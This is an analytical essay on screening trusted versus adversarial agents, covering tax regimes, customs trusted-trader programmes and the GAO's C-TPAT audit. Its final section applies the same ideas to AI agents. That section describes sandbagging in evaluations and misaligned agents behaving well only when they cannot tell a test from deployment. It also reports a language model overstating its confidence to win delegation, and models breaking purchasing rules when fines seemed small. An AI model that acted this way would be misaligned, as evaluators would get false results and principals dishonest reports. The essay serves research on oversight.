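| Advice from the IRS before filing | None directly, but they gain little from it | All who keep their schemes secret | Useful when the law is unclear |
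| Repayment of costs after winning a dispute | None directly, but they rarely win | Most of them | Useful when an auditor is wrong |

Consent to disclose foreign accounts comes closest to an ideal entry requirement, because it places almost no burden on an honest taxpayer and could expose an offshore evader. It still would not guarantee detection. The IRS would have to know which bank to ask, and an evader could put the account in someone else's name, at the risk that this person would take the money.

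These features do little to stop people from concealing cash income. Raskolnikov suggests barring some likely evaders from the compliance regime, including people who file no return and informal workers such as street vendors, whose compliance rate is only about 13 per cent. Anyone caught evading tax in the compliance regime could not choose it again. Other evaders could therefore avoid the higher fines until they were first caught, and some honest street vendors would have to face them.

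Raskolnikov expected only partial separation, with mostly gamers in the deterrence regime and a mixture in the compliance regime. Some honest taxpayers might also choose the deterrence regime because they value the right to a trial, even though they never expect to use it.

Unlike the customs office with two lanes, the IRS would audit both groups at the same rate. Raskolnikov argues that a promise to do so would be credible because the IRS would have conflicting reasons to break it. Auditing the deterrence regime more would deter the gamers there, while auditing the compliance regime more would expose the gamers hiding in it. Because the scheme would not shift audits between the groups, the marginal-response rule for moving inspections does not apply, and any gain in compliance would have to come from higher fines for gamers and better treatment of everyone else.

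### Is there a simpler way to catch gamers?

Zelenak (2009), in *Tax Enforcement for Gamers*, responded that American law already had a special regime for the most important group of gamers, the users of tax shelters. Rules issued in 2003 required taxpayers to tell the IRS about many transactions of the kind used in shelters. In 2004 Congress added a penalty for each failure to disclose, which for individuals was $10,000, or $100,000 if the IRS had listed the transaction as tax avoidance. Advisers also had to report the transactions and keep lists of their clients, so the IRS would probably hear about a shelter even if the taxpayer didn't disclose it.

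These rules sort transactions instead of people. A taxpayer does not have to declare a type, and honest taxpayers who avoid shelters face no new conditions. Zelenak cites statements by two senior IRS officials that the rules had largely ended the mass marketing of abusive shelters. But the officials were describing their own agency's success, and their statements do not measure tax avoidance before and after the change.

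Zelenak also objected to combining heavy fines with rare detection. Suppose ten taxpayers each try to avoid $100,000 in tax. If the IRS catches all ten and imposes a 20 per cent penalty, each pays $120,000. If it catches only one and charges that person $1.2 million in tax and penalties, the expected cost to each taxpayer is the same, but the other nine pay nothing. Economists who care only about deterrence would be indifferent between the two approaches, but Zelenak considered the first much fairer.

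The objection most relevant to other two-track systems is that honest taxpayers would bear the burden of separation, as the trusted type does in the insurance and education models. Most people would probably choose the compliance regime, some because they fear the high fines or looking like gamers. They would then lose access to the courts and face a presumption that the government is right. Raskolnikov does not claim that either change is good for them; both are meant to make the regime unattractive to gamers.

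Raskolnikov does not appear to have published a direct reply, but addressed part of this argument in the original article, noting that people routinely give up similar rights in credit card contracts and plea bargains. The article also suggests that a government concerned about rights could rely on milder features, such as bank disclosure and advice before filing. These would burden honest taxpayers less, but fewer avoiders would stay out.

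Zelenak conceded that Raskolnikov's plan would reach avoiders who do not use tax shelters, whom the disclosure rules miss. Neither estimated how much tax this group avoids. Zelenak was only "inclined" to prefer the existing system and thought the comparison needed much more work.

### Do people sort themselves in the laboratory?

Laura Kalambokidis and colleagues tested a simpler choice of tax regimes in an experiment. Bombyk, one of their research assistants, analyses the results in a master's paper, *An Experimental Study of Taxpayer Compliance Behavior Under Alternative Reporting Regimes*. The paper starts from the observation that neither Raskolnikov nor Falkinger and Walther had tested whether taxpayers would sort themselves. Falkinger and Walther's related proposal, made in 1991, was to offer a lower tax rate to anyone who accepted a higher penalty for under-reporting, and to audit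 everyone else more.

The 330 participants, most of them students, earned money by sorting words into alphabetical groups and then paid tax on it. In the first stage, they reported their own income under varying tax rates, penalties and chances of an audit. This showed how readily each person cheated when there was only one regime. In the second stage, they could pay to skip a tedious tax form, which showed how much they disliked paperwork.

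In the third stage, participants chose between two regimes before earning their income. Under *automatic reporting*, the computer recorded their true income, so they could not cheat. Depending on the round, they filled in a long form, a short form or no form. Under *self-reporting*, they always had to fill in the long form but could report any income. The tax rate was 15 per cent, and a person caught under-reporting paid the missing tax plus a penalty of twice that amount.

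The table compares the third stage with the rounds of the first stage that had the same tax rate and penalty. The last column, calculated from Bombyk's figures, covers all participants, including those who chose automatic reporting.

| Chance of an audit | Cheated when there was no choice | Chose self-reporting | Cheated, among self-reporters | Cheated, among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 72% | 81% | 58% |
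| 10% | 49% | 59% | 69% | 41% |
| 50% | 24% | 36% | 29% | 11% |

The participants sorted themselves to some extent. At each audit rate, cheating was more common among people who chose self-reporting than among all participants when there was no choice. People who had hidden more income in the first stage were also more likely to choose self-reporting later, even after Bombyk allowed for how much they disliked paperwork.

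The sorting was far from complete. About 23 per cent of participants had never cheated in the first stage, even when there was no chance of an audit. In Bombyk's main estimates, these people were only 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to choose self-reporting than similar participants who had cheated. Across all the rounds, about 35 per cent of self-reporters reported their income honestly, so a tax authority would have been wrong to treat every self-reporter as a cheat. Bombyk could not explain why these honest self-reporters had often accepted extra paperwork for a chance to cheat that they did not use.

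Paperwork also did not affect people's choices as expected. People who had paid in the second stage to avoid the form were more likely to choose automatic reporting. But the length of the form under automatic reporting had no detectable effect on this choice, even though automatic reporting saved no paperwork when its form was long.

Fewer participants cheated once they could choose automatic reporting. Cheating fell by about 5 percentage points with no audits, 8 points with a 10 per cent chance of an audit and 13 points with a 50 per cent chance. Aggregate compliance rose, but automatic reporting made cheating impossible, so anyone who chose it had to comply. The choice also always came last, when participants had more experience of the game. The result does not show that sorting people improves compliance when both tracks still allow cheating.

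The effect on the amount of income reported is less clear. With no audits, the average share of income left unreported was about 51 per cent whether or not participants could choose automatic reporting. Bombyk does not state whether the figure for those given the choice includes participants who used automatic reporting. If it does, the total amount hidden barely changed, which would mean that fewer people cheated but each hid more. If it covers only self-reporters, the total fell by more than a quarter.

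The experiment also differs from real taxation in ways that affect who cheats. Participants' behaviour was only weakly related to whether they said cheating on taxes could be justified. One participant reported cheating whenever possible in the experiment but said they would never cheat on their actual taxes. Some participants who appeared to exploit the system were probably treating the experiment as a game.

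Automatic reporting nevertheless has an advantage over a fast lane with light inspection, because an adversarial agent that enters it can do no harm. Bombyk cites research by the economist Joel Slemrod showing that about 1 per cent of American income goes unreported when employers report it and withhold the tax, compared with 56 per cent when there is little or no independent reporting. The people who earn these two kinds of income may differ, but the size of the gap suggests that opportunity matters a great deal. The 34 business owners in the experiment did not cheat significantly more than everyone else, but the group may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

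### A clean record may only show who joined

A programme for trusted agents can have a good record because its members were already more compliant when they joined (a *selection effect*) or because joining made them more compliant (a *treatment effect*).

The IRS already runs the Compliance Assurance Process, which is close to a pilot of the compliance regime for large companies. A company that joins tries to settle its uncertain tax questions with the IRS before filing its return, and in exchange it faces less extensive audits after filing. According to Raskolnikov, the programme attracts only companies that want to file correctly and do not try to minimise their taxes at all costs. If so, they could have an excellent record even if the programme did not change what any of them paid. Neither Raskolnikov nor Bombyk reports a measured effect on compliance.

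Trusted-trader programmes face the same problem on a larger scale. The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) began in the United States in November 2001 and had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, including importers, customs brokers, trucking firms, airlines and shipping lines. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the programme's records for fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

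To join, a company must show that it meets minimum security standards. It has to assess its risks, screen its business partners and employees, control access to its buildings and keep written procedures for sealing containers. Customs staff review this evidence before admitting the company to the first of three tiers, which carries conditional benefits. The company reaches the second tier once staff have validated its actual practices, and the third if it exceeds the standards.

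Paperwork such as written procedures is a weak test of whether a company is adversarial. Validation is more likely to separate adversarial companies from the rest, because it compares the documents with what the company does. Granting some benefits before validation therefore lets an adversarial company obtain them with paperwork alone.

CTPAT members receive lower risk scores in the system that customs uses to select cargo for examination, and the scores can fall further in the higher tiers. Members may also use faster lanes at land borders and unload ships sooner. The *CTPAT 2024 Impact Report*, published by the consultancy CT Strategies, estimates that reduced examinations saved members more than $47 million in fiscal year 2024, an average of about $4,300 each, although the savings are probably very unequal. Like the fall in Belize's customs intervention rate, this figure measures a reduced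 burden on traders, not compliance.

### What the violation figures leave out

C-TPAT members appear to have far fewer security incidents than other traders. GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain over the five years, including seizures of drugs and counterfeit goods. Members were involved in about 2,200, or roughly 1 per cent, although they accounted for more than half of US imports by value in 2023. On these figures, members' cargo had about one-hundredth as many incidents per dollar as other cargo.

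That comparison is misleading because it divides incidents by the value of goods. About 81 per cent of the incidents involved express carriers, which handle large numbers of parcels. A thousand cheap parcels offer many more opportunities for a seizure than one container of the same value. If every incident involving a member occurred outside express delivery, members would account for about 5 per cent of the incidents there, five times the headline share.

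Customs also inspects members' cargo less, so it should find fewer violations even if members smuggle as often as everyone else. In the two-lane port described earlier, 6 trusted importers start breaking the rules once they are in the fast lane, and customs catches about one of them every three periods. The lane would seem almost free of violations, even though joining it had made these importers less compliant.

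GAO found serious gaps in the records too. The headquarters log left out incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices discovered. Some incidents may also appear more than once, because staff make a separate entry for each member involved. Recorded incidents involving members roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Customs officials said this was because staff had begun recording seizures of chemicals used to make fentanyl and of goods with small trademark violations. Members' share of all incidents rose from about 0.6 to about 2 per cent in a year, apparently with no comparable change in their behaviour.

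An incident does not necessarily mean that a member did something wrong, either. An airline can unknowingly carry a package of drugs, and customs may list several companies before working out which was responsible. Airlines accounted for about 35 per cent of the incidents involving members, and shipping lines for another 26 per cent, although together they made up less than 1 per cent of the membership. Companies that carry other people's goods have many more chances to appear in the log than a small importer.

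GAO set out to count incidents, examine enforcement and check whether customs had met its legal duties, not to estimate how many companies became more compliant because of the programme. These figures therefore don't establish whether the programme changed compliance among members or in aggregate.

### When members keep their status

C-TPAT could still improve its members' conduct if they feared losing their benefits, but GAO's findings cast doubt on how strong that incentive is. The programme's guidance requires staff to investigate every security incident involving a member and decide who was at fault. Staff completed only 35 of these investigations in five years, fewer than 2 per 100 incidents. Officials said that they investigated only when the programme's leaders told them to, and that the written guidance was out of date.

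One airline was involved in a seizure of prescription medicines in September 2021. Customs staff recorded that they would not investigate and gave no reason. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before customs suspended it in October 2023. After customs reinstated it in April 2024, it was involved in another 76 by the end of September, including one on the day it returned. Some of the increase may reflect the new recording rules, and the airline may not have been to blame for every incident. But without investigations, customs could not tell whether the airline was unlucky, careless or complicit.

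According to GAO's count, customs suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved in incidents, or about 35 per cent. The true number may be lower, since 30 of the 166 records seemed to be duplicates. Officials said they prefer to help members correct security problems before punishing them. This may be sensible for a company that made an honest mistake, but the threat of losing membership status is less effective if members do not know what would lead to it.

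If the port always expelled importers whose fraud it discovered, an adversarial importer would lose about 270 in future savings. If it expelled them only a third of the time, the expected loss would fall to about 90. Customs would then have to rely more on fines and inspections, although it had promised members fewer inspections.

### How a programme could measure its own effect

To compare violation rates fairly, customs would need to inspect a random sample of similar shipments from members and non-members, at the same rate and equally thoroughly, in addition to the inspections it chooses using risk scores. The comparison would show whether members comply more often, and so whether they deserve lighter treatment, but not the reason for any difference.

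To measure the treatment effect, customs could vet a group of applicants, admit a random half of those that passed and make the others wait a year. Both halves would have chosen to apply and met the same standard, so a later difference in their violation rates would be due to membership. Customs would have to check both halves with the same additional random inspections, or it would again find fewer violations among members because it inspected them less.

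Even this experiment would miss the effect on companies that never applied. The main purpose of a fast lane is to free inspectors to check everyone else, so much of any gain in compliance should occur outside the programme. An evaluation of aggregate compliance would have to compare whole ports that introduced the lanes with similar ports that had not yet, and count the companies that stopped trading or moved elsewhere. The EU is introducing its "trust and check" status gradually, so customs authorities may be able to make this comparison before every port has changed.

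## Can AI agents of unknown alignment be screened?

A company that lets an AI agent spend its money faces much the same problem as the customs office. An *AI agent* is a system that takes actions, such as placing orders or running code, as well as answering questions. Its *alignment* is how closely its aims match those of the people it works for. Developers shape those aims through training but cannot yet reliably determine them by examining the finished system, so a company must decide how much freedom to give an agent without knowing its type.

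Unlike an importer, an AI agent also has no money of its own to pay a fine, and it usually cannot quit. But the company can decide what the agent may do and can run as many tests as it likes on copies of the agent.

### Hidden bias and hidden capability

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) developed a general theory of such decisions. In their theory, an agent's type consists of its preferences and its capability, which covers both the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. The designer (the principal) observes neither, and commits in advance to a rule that sets the agent's rewards or permissions based on its behaviour before deployment, such as its score on an evaluation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that make deployment depend on evaluated capability, and Bergemann and colleagues treat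 these as rules of this kind.

An agent can conceal a capability but cannot fake one. A system that can find a software flaw may deliberately fail to report it in a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but a system that cannot find the flaw has nothing to report. Capability is therefore verifiable evidence of the kind Green and Laffont studied. However, a badly aligned agent can present itself as a well-aligned one, unless agents' preferences happen to vary with their capability.

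The agent also acts after it is assessed, so it can misreport its type and then disobey the instructions that go with the report, much as a smuggler can join the fast lane to smuggle. The designer's rule has to deter this combination as well as each act alone.

In an example that applies the theory's equations, an AI agent sets the budget for each of a company's repair jobs. The right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of euros, and only the agent can see it. The agent's *bias*, *b*, is how much more than the right amount it prefers to spend. The company's loss on a job is the square of the difference between the actual and the right budget. The company's only control is a cap, *m*, on each budget. The agent spends the right amount plus *b*, or *m* if that is lower.

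### Setting the cap

Suppose first that the company knows the agent's bias, *b*. Raising the cap, *m*, slightly makes the agent spend slightly more on the jobs where the cap binds. This hurts the company when the right budget is below the cap and helps it when the right budget is above. The net benefit is proportional to (1 − *m*)² − *b*², so the best cap is 1 − *b*. An agent with a bias of 0.1 should get a cap of 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.5 a cap of 0.5.

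If the company does not know the bias and sets one cap for every agent, it has to balance (1 − *m*)² against the average of *b*². The best common cap is therefore

*m*\* = 1 − √(average of *b*²)

provided that no possible bias exceeds this cap. If biases of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average of *b*² is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, and the cap is about 0.64. The condition holds, because 0.5 is below 0.64.

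| Arrangement | Cap if bias is 0.1 | Cap if bias is 0.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company knows the bias | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.046 |
| One common cap | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.057 |
| Both kinds of agent get the looser cap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.075 |
| No AI, fixed budget of 0.5 | – | – | 0.083 |
| AI with no cap | none | none | 0.130 |

The common cap is too tight for the better agent and too loose for the worse one, but it performs much better than a fixed budget or an unrestricted agent. Even a company that knew it had the worse agent would gain nothing from using it, because under a cap of 0.5, an agent with a bias of 0.5 always spends the full amount.

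### Why a menu of permissions fails

The company might try to achieve the result in the first row of the table by offering a menu of two caps, 0.9 for agents that report a low bias and 0.5 for the rest. An agent's own loss is the squared difference between the actual budget and the one it prefers. The next table gives each agent's average loss under the two caps.

| Agent's bias | Loss under cap of 0.9 | Loss under cap of 0.5 | Gain from the looser cap |
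|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.333 | 0.261 |

Both agents choose the looser cap, and the more biased one gains nearly four times as much from it. The menu therefore leads to the outcome in the third row of the earlier table, which is worse for the company than having no menu.

A penalty on the looser cap would reverse the sorting, as at the port, because the less biased agent would give up the cap once the penalty exceeded 0.069, while the more biased agent would keep it until the penalty exceeded 0.261. Separation would require a friction that burdened the more biased agent about 3.8 times as much per unit as the less biased one, and a report that any agent can make freely does not do this.

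Bergemann and colleagues' Proposition 4 generalizes this point. If every type can take every action and imitate every other type, and no possible bias exceeds the common cap, then no menu of permitted actions does better than the single cap. This holds even for menus with more complicated options, such as a permitted range with a gap in the middle.

The proof starts with an arbitrary menu and replaces each option with a cap that leaves the agent choosing it equally well off, which never increases the designer's loss. Because agents choose freely, more biased agents end up with caps at least as high as those of less biased agents, whereas the designer would prefer to give them lower ones. A single cap therefore lies between the one each agent chooses and the one the designer would prefer for that agent. Bunching every type at this cap never increases the designer's loss either.

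A company could still gain by learning an agent's bias in a way that does not depend on the agent's choices, for instance by examining its internal workings. In the example, knowing the bias perfectly would reduce the average loss by about a fifth, from 0.057 to 0.046.

Training methods that make an agent's bias more predictable may help little. If every agent had a bias of exactly 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5, the loss would fall only slightly, to 0.054. When average bias is higher, predictability can increase the loss. If biases of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely, the best cap gives a loss of about 0.064, compared with 0.065 if every agent has a bias of 0.35. The cap already limits the damage from the more biased agents, so the company benefits from the chance of getting a less biased one.

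### When capability reveals alignment

Evaluation is more useful if alignment varies with capability. In Bergemann and colleagues' Proposition 3, a system of capability *c* cannot take any action above *c*, whatever its cap. In the repair example, it could not manage a job with a budget larger than *c*. The designer knows how bias depends on capability but needs an evaluation to learn a particular system's capability.

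For systems to perform honestly, the cap must then never fall as demonstrated capability rises. If a lower score brought a higher cap, a capable system would have a reason to sandbag.

Suppose more capable systems are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*. The most capable system, with *c* = 1, has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9. A system with *c* = 0.6 has a bias of 0.26 and cannot exceed 0.6 anyway. The caps the designer would choose with full knowledge rise with capability, so strong systems have no reason to hide their ability. Since weak systems cannot fake ability, evaluation achieves as much as full knowledge would.

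Suppose that more capable systems are more biased, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. The ideal cap is 0.78 for a system with *c* = 0.8 and 0.70 for one with *c* = 1, so the stronger system would do better by passing for the weaker one. Proposition 3 shows that a single cap for all systems is then optimal, so the evaluation doesn't help the designer decide permissions. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75.

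Bias could also be greatest among moderately capable systems. The designer would then set one cap for all of those systems and looser caps for the strongest, which can prove by their scores that they are not in the middle group.

The theory does not show which pattern describes real AI systems. It also assumes that two systems with the same capability have the same bias. If equally capable systems differed in alignment, each could imitate the other, and the problem in Proposition 4 would presumably recur at every level of capability. Proposition 3 considers only upper limits on what a system may do. Bergemann and colleagues say such limits are not always the best permissions, though the limits came close in simulations.

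Richer tools could overcome these limits. If the company could later verify the right budget for every job and reward the agent accordingly, it could get exactly the behaviour it wanted without knowing the agent's type. Bergemann and colleagues consider using a weaker AI to monitor a stronger one, observing its bias and choosing its rewards. They construct a set of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Even if the monitor has an unknown bias, its best choice is a schedule that makes the stronger AI act as the human wishes. This works only if the monitor diagnoses the stronger AI correctly and the rewards affect that AI's behaviour.

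Their main framework covers one round of assessment. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the theory to repeated decisions, in which monitoring can determine an agent's later permissions. The agent's conduct then affects what the designer learns about it, as it does for firms with inspection records.

### Limiting an agent without learning its type

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who constrains an AI without trying to find out whether it is aligned. The AI chooses which patients receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. The designer fixes the share of each patient group that the AI must treat, and limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who will benefit.

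Each patient the treatment helps counts as +1 and each patient it harms as −1. In a group where 90 per cent would benefit, treating everyone scores 0.8 per patient. An AI with perfect data and a quota of 90 per cent scores 0.9 if it is aligned and 0.7 if it is misaligned, because a misaligned AI includes everyone who would be harmed. In a group where half would benefit, treating everyone or nobody scores zero, while an AI with a quota of 50 per cent scores 0.5 if aligned and −0.5 if misaligned.

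With unrestricted data, what the designer could gain always equals what it could lose. Restricting the data can improve this trade-off. In groups where treatment usually does not help, the designer should let the data identify beneficiaries as clearly as possible but may limit how clearly the data identify people who would be harmed. In groups where treatment usually helps, the reverse applies. A cautious designer relies on the AI only in groups where close to half would benefit, because making the same decision for everyone works worst there. A bolder designer also uses the AI in other groups.

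### Tests that an agent cannot tell from deployment

Both approaches limit what a deployed agent may do. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers a principal that cannot restrict or punish the agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. If a misaligned agent knows when it is being tested, it will behave well until it is deployed, so the principal learns nothing from the test. The paper examines what happens if the agent cannot tell a test from the real task and does not remember earlier tests.

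In each test, and again in deployment, the agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. A misaligned agent gains *R* if it takes the bad action in deployment, loses 1 if it takes the good action there, and gets 0 if the principal never deploys it. Suppose the principal runs *N* tests and deploys only agents that take the good action every time. Because every episode looks the same, a misaligned agent has to take the good action with the same probability, *p*, in all of them. Its expected payoff is

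*p*ᴺ[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

The first factor is the chance of passing every test and the second is the payoff from deployment. The agent would never be deployed if it always behaved badly, but if it always behaved well, it would do what it dislikes once deployed. Its best choice is in between, at *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). The table gives the results for *R* = 1.

| Number of tests | Chance of good action in each | Chance that a misaligned agent passes all |
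|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better in each one, but its chance of passing them all still falls towards zero, which is called the *screening effect*. The tests don't burden an aligned agent, because it takes the good action anyway. Unlike the menu of caps, they therefore burden only the misaligned type.

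The same uncertainty also has a *disciplining effect*, since a misaligned agent that reaches deployment may still take the good action there. The principal sometimes does better by relying on this effect than by screening. Suppose *R* is 9 and the principal gains 1 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned agent then values deployment enough to behave well up to 90 per cent of the time in exchange for it. The principal can run many tests and promise to deploy any agent that behaves well in just under 90 per cent of them. Misaligned agents behave well just often enough to qualify, and equally often once deployed, so the principal gains an average of about 0.8 from each. If half of all agents are misaligned, the principal's average payoff is about 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it deployed only aligned agents.

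In this scheme, the principal learns from the test results which agents are misaligned but deploys them anyway. As in the port with heavy inspections, the gain comes from better behavior, not from sorting.

Discipline depends on the principal committing to its standard. An agent that behaved well only 60 per cent of the time would still be worth deploying, so the principal would be tempted to relax the standard, and agents that expected this would behave worse. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the principal can never do better than perfect screening. Screening does not need commitment if the agent cannot remember earlier tests. If it can remember them, the principal can still create uncertainty by randomising the number of tests, but this helps only if the principal can commit to its plan.

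In practice, agents may be able to tell tests from deployment. Bergemann and colleagues cite research by Needham and others in which advanced models distinguished records of evaluations from records of deployment well above chance. Chen and colleagues show that the principal can still screen almost perfectly with enough tests, as long as no clue ever proves to the agent that it is in deployment. The principal may need many more tests, though. Suppose that *R* is 1 again and only one test in ten is realistic enough for an agent to mistake it for the real task. A misaligned agent would then have a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests, instead of 1.3 per cent, and it would take about 50 tests to reduce its chance of passing to 3 per cent.

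The method suits tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly and grade reliably, and in which a bad action during a test does no harm. Writing a mathematical proof fits this description better than running a business for a year. Chen and colleagues also warn that repeatedly running a system with altered memories could be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

### What agents claim about themselves

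AI agents increasingly find and hire other agents through public registries that list what each one offers to do. Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* models such a registry. If claims are free and nobody checks them, unreliable agents copy any wording that earns trust, so the only possible equilibrium is pooling, in which claims don't distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones. Providers would then gain nothing by making their agents more reliable, so none would pay to do so.

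A burdensome check can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones. Let *g* be the gain from being recognised as reliable, *k* the burden of the check on a reliable agent, and *d* the additional burden on an unreliable one. Separation is possible exactly when *k* ≤ *g* and *k* + *d* > *g*. This assumes, as Spence's model does, that both types gain the same amount. An agent that wanted trust in order to abuse it would gain more than *g*, so *k* + *d* would have to exceed that larger gain.

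Mittal illustrates the model with simulated agents that are right 92 or 55 per cent of the time. Without checks, the share of providers that invest in reliability falls from half to almost none. When faking reliability costs 1.5 times what it gains, 58 per cent invest. The difference grows when agents pass work along a chain. With five agents in a row, the final result is correct about 5 per cent of the time without checks and more than 80 per cent with them. Sorting alone would achieve about 66 per cent, and the rest comes from assuming that further checks catch half the remaining errors. The simulation uses no language models, so it shows only what the assumptions imply.

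Such checks require tasks with known answers and agents with lasting identities. They also have to be repeated, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged listing. An unreliable agent may wrongly rate itself as reliable. A check will not deter such an agent, so the check has to sort agents by their results instead of relying on them to sort themselves.

Even an agent that knows its chances of success may not report them honestly. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this model, because a user who trusted every confident report would attribute a failure after such a report to bad luck, and the agent could therefore exaggerate without harming its reputation. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told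 it its true probability of success on each task, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

Scoring agents for accuracy does not fully solve this. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that is penalised by the square of the difference between its reported confidence and its true chance of success, but may act alone only if its reported confidence meets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent and the true chance is 60 per cent. The penalty for reporting 80 per cent is 0.2², or 0.04, so the agent will exaggerate whenever acting alone is worth more than that to it. A confidence report that determines whether an agent may act alone is therefore less informative than one that affects nothing.

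### Do AI agents respond to expected penalties?

The enforcement models assume that an agent compares its gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this on twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant and choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and was slower. The instructions told the model to be cost-conscious and described an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000.

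The experimenters varied how firmly they worded the regulation and what they said about enforcement. In one version they mentioned no penalty, and in the others they told the model that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, that an audit was possible and the fine was $4,800, or that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Complying cost an extra $2,400, so a company that cared only about money would break the rule under the smallest fine and comply under the largest. The experimenters ran each combination 25 times per model.

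Across all wordings and fines, compliance varied by model from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. Mentioning the small fine often reduced compliance. The table shows five of the affected models.

| Model | Firm wording, no fine mentioned | Firm wording, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
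| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

Under the firm wording, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 per cent compliance when the fine was large. Okamoto and colleagues compare the pattern to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents picked up their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

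That reading is plausible, but there is another. When a regulation states no penalty, a model may assume a serious one. Telling it that audits are unlikely and the fine is small would then lower the penalty it expects, and compliance would fall as deterrence theory predicts. Five of the twelve models also showed no effect under the firm wording, complying every time with or without the small fine. With only 25 trials per combination, a drop of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

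Other results are harder to explain by expected penalties alone. When the instructions included a manager's permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine, although the permission did not change the law or the fine. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance under the small fine from 8 to 92 per cent, but had no clear effect on GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model.

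In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, not the AI. The results therefore show how models weigh a legal risk on someone else's behalf, which is what a company using a purchasing agent needs to know. They are weaker evidence of whether a threat to an AI's own permissions would deter it.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer to that question. Four players repeatedly received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put in a shared pot. Contributing benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. When the players were human, letting them punish one another raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In groups of language-model agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

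The marginal-response rule for allocating inspections still applies to such agents, but a principal cannot assume that more enforcement will increase compliance or that two models will respond alike. A company can test this by having a model make the same purchasing decision thousands of times at different audit rates, which a customs office cannot do with an importer.

### Are an AI's preferences stable enough?

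Bergemann and colleagues give two accounts of what an AI's "preferences" might be. They could be the rewards that training has instilled, which are usually too complex for anyone to inspect. Or the word could be shorthand for coherent behaviour, with no claim about the system's inner life. An AI then has preferences if it chooses consistently enough for an economist to describe its choices as maximising something.

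Strategic behaviour may not require a system to understand its situation. If developers retrain systems they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that remains will tend to be the kind they do not catch. A population selected this way can look as if it were responding to incentives.

Evidence on consistency is mixed. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to choose between films. At a low randomness setting, they gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 95 per cent of the time on average, and the larger models ranked the films similarly when the wording changed. By contrast, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies when it varied how it asked models what a described person would prefer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models'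 choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Describing the situation differently shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports the most relevant finding for screening. When models were used in different settings, their rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. Screening depends on those rates. In the repair example, each unit of friction has to burden the more biased agent about 3.8 times as much as the less biased one. A requirement that achieves this in one setting may fail in another, even if neither agent's ranking of its options changes.

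An agent with stable preferences could also misjudge its situation. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment made coherent decisions, but it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its own reputation was. It therefore exaggerated less than the theory predicted in some situations. A principal that used only the equilibrium to decide how much to check would have expected more exaggeration in those situations than the model produced.

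It is reasonable to treat an importer's type as a lasting trait of the firm, but an AI agent's type may be a trait of the combination of model, instructions and tools. A company that changes any of these may have to screen the agent again.
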